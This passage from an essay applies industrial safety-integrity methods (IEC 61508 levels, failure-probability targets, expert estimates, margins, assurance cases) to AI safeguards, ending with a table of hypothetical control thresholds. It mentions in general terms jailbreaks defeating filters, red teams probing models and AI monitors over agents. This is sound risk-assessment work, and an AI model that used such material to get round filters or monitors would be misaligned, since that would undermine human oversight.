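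This fills a gap in the ordinary levels. A network that reads one pressure gauge and a network that interprets a busy street may need the same SIL, but the second is much harder to check. A language model would be near the top of both scales, because users can type anything and many different answers may be acceptable. But the proposal has the same weakness as the software tables in IEC 61508. Nobody has shown that a given set of methods keeps an AI component's failure rate below a given value.

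*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that the AI industry already has something like SILs in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. It recommends common industry standards for the individual hazards within them, similar to the car industry's integrity levels. Such standards would make companies easier to compare. But a capability level mainly describes how dangerous a model could be, so it serves as a key risk indicator (KRI). Each level would still need to specify how well the safeguards have to work.

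### Asking experts for the numbers

When there are no failure records, analysts can ask experts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts methods used by nuclear and aerospace engineers. Assessors trace how each aspect of an AI system, such as its capabilities or the tools it can access, could lead to harm in the outside world. They assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. The framework then combines the results into an overall estimate.

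SaferAI, the French non-profit where Campos works, has applied expert judgement in more detail to a single field, cybersecurity. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), its researchers and their colleagues describe nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divide each attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The estimates come from a Delphi survey of human experts and from language models instructed to act as experts, both using scores from benchmarks of hacking tasks. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its estimated range, which gives a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

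These methods link test scores to harm, which the Cybench example by Campos and colleagues did not do. They also cover ways of causing harm that no test includes, and they produce a written list of assumptions that others can challenge.

The main objection to using expert estimates is that experts disagree and events seldom show who was right. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave 0.38%, although the participants had spent months exchanging arguments. A question about one type of cyberattack is narrower and should be easier, but an eightfold difference like this one can still change the SIL.

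Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds with an unguarded model. As in the earlier hypothetical case, there are 50 attempts a year and the tolerance is 0.0005 attacks a year.

| | Chance of success, unguarded | Required PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.0002 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| Second expert | 0.002 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| Third expert | 0.02 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
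| Median of the three | 0.002 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| Mean of the three | 0.0074 | 0.0014 | SIL 2 |

The choice between the median and the mean alone changes the required PFD by a factor of nearly four. The mean is higher because the most worried expert's estimate dominates it. A good argument for using the mean is that an attack one expert considers likely contributes heavily to the expected harm, even if the other experts are probably right. A developer should choose between them before it sees the experts' answers, because afterwards it can pick the one that gives a target its safeguards already meet.

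Analysts can reduce the problem by first asking the experts questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. This helps only if skill at those questions predicts skill at judging attacks that have never happened. Language models acting as experts cost little to use and can revise their estimates as often as needed, but ten of them provide much less information than ten people because their forecasting errors are closely correlated.

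Even if a developer uses expert estimates to work out that the safeguards need a PFD of 0.005, someone still has to find out whether the safeguards achieve it. If experts estimate that too, the developer is comparing one set of opinions with another.

### Margins and safer designs

Engineers often manage without a failure probability by building in a margin. Manufacturers test a pressure vessel well above its working pressure, so that moderate errors in the design calculations do not matter. An AI developer could set a similar margin on an attacker's effort. If it expects a determined novice to give up after 40 hours, it could require that a red team of novices get no usable help from the model in 400 hours.

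Such a target is easy to understand and hard to meet by adjusting an estimate, but its size is hard to choose. Engineers know how steel behaves between its working pressure and its breaking point, but nobody knows whether ten times the effort makes an attack on a given filter slightly or much more likely to succeed. A new jailbreak could also cut the effort needed from 400 hours to a few minutes.

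An inherently safer design removes the danger, so safeguards have less to do. IEC 61508 puts this first in its order of preference. A developer could leave specialised weapons research out of a model's training data, keep an agent away from equipment it does not need, or decide not to release the weights. These measures don't rely on recognising harmful requests, so clever wording doesn't defeat them. Removing the knowledge from the weights would also give some protection if the weights were stolen, whereas filters would give none.

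Omitting dangerous material makes a model less useful, since the biology that helps someone make a pathogen also helps people develop vaccines. It is also difficult to prove that the danger is gone, because the model may infer the missing information from related material, or a user may supply the missing documents. By contrast, an inspector can confirm that a site holds less petrol by checking the level in the tank.

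### Assurance cases

An *assurance case*, or *safety case*, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller claims until it can support each with evidence. The evidence can include numbers but doesn't have to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes qualitative arguments as accepted practice in conventional safety work and AI alignment. The IEC's draft of Part 1 also allows a company to use a safety case to show that it has met the standard's requirements.

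According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the traditional argument requires engineers to understand almost completely how the critical components behave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they recommend relying on the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guard systems, the most important of which engineers can understand fully.

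Braband and Schäbe reach almost the same position through statistics. Even their simplest example needed complicated mathematics, so they see only two ways to avoid a long assessment. Either the AI's mistakes must have no critical consequences, or a simple conventional system with the required SIL must check all its dangerous decisions and block the harmful ones.

This agreement carries some weight, because people who expect to calculate AI's error rate and people who doubt that anyone can understand AI both want something simpler in charge. But Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards need AI themselves, since a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles and a guard for a language model has to understand language. They suggest limiting the trust in each AI component, for example by using several different ones or dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined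 situations.

Khlaaf also wants developers to define the operating conditions. Engineers of automated vehicles specify an *operational design domain*, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather, and make safety claims only for that domain. Khlaaf considers the risks of general-purpose models impossible to assess without such a domain, because the models have too many uses. A developer could state that its evidence covers text conversations of up to a certain length in 20 named languages, and block or separately test everything else. The claim would be narrower but much easier to check. The developer would also lose some customers, since people pay for a general-purpose model partly because they can use it for anything.

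An assurance case can also contain a numerical target. *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines measures taken during design with measures that act while the system runs. It states the criteria for accepting risk as explicit claims in the argument, so a reader can see which number the developer has accepted and which evidence supports it.

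The usual criticism of assurance cases is that developers write their own and look for evidence that supports them. An independent reviewer can correct for this only if the case makes claims specific enough to refute, such as "no one on the red team obtained a complete procedure" rather than "the safeguards are robust".

### What a developer could write as a KCI

Each approach leads to a different type of control threshold. The examples in the table are hypothetical and apply to the first model in the earlier calculation, whose safeguards needed a PFD of 0.005.

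| Approach | Possible KCI | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI kept out of the safety function (level D) | A conventional mechanism that meets SIL 2 blocks the agent's outside connections | A conventional mechanism can prevent the harm |
| Class II requirements | The filter complies with IEC 61508 and TS 22440 for SIL 2 | The required methods produce the required reliability |
| Share of the failure budget | The bound on the filter's error rate, plus the chance that the bound is wrong, is below 0.005 | The test requests represent real attempts |
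| AI-SIL | Developers have completed every method prescribed for the filter's AI-SIL | The methods suit the difficulty of the task |
| Expert estimates | The experts' mean estimate, with safeguards in place, is below 0.0005 attacks a year | The experts' judgement is sound on average |
| Margin | No red team of novices gets usable help in 400 hours | Attackers have no much better method |
| Inherently safer design | Auditors find no listed weapons material in a random sample of the training data | The model cannot reconstruct what was removed |
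| Assurance case | An independent reviewer accepts every claim in the case for the stated operating conditions | The reviewer is competent and free to refuse |

These thresholds differ most when the model improves. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold increase in an attacker's chance of success lowered the required PFD from 0.005 to 0.0005. A developer using the failure budget would then need about 22,000 clean tests instead of 1,700. One that relied on experts could ask them again, and one following IEC 61508 would move from the SIL 2 requirements to those for SIL 3.

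The other approaches give less guidance. No formula shows whether the red team should now have 800 hours or 4,000, and a reviewer of an assurance case would have to decide how much more evidence was enough. Removing training data differs because, if it works, it prevents part of the increase in danger. The developer would then see a lower KRI score and could keep its existing KCI.

A developer can also combine the approaches, and in most cases it should. For an agent, it could block outside connections with a conventional mechanism and use an AI monitor for the actions the agent can still take. It would then need a numerical claim only for the monitor, and only for the harm the agent could do without a connection. With a public chatbot, the danger is in the helpful answer itself, which has to reach the user, so the developer can't use a barrier of that kind. It must either defend a numerical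 claim for its filters or explain why it released the model without one.
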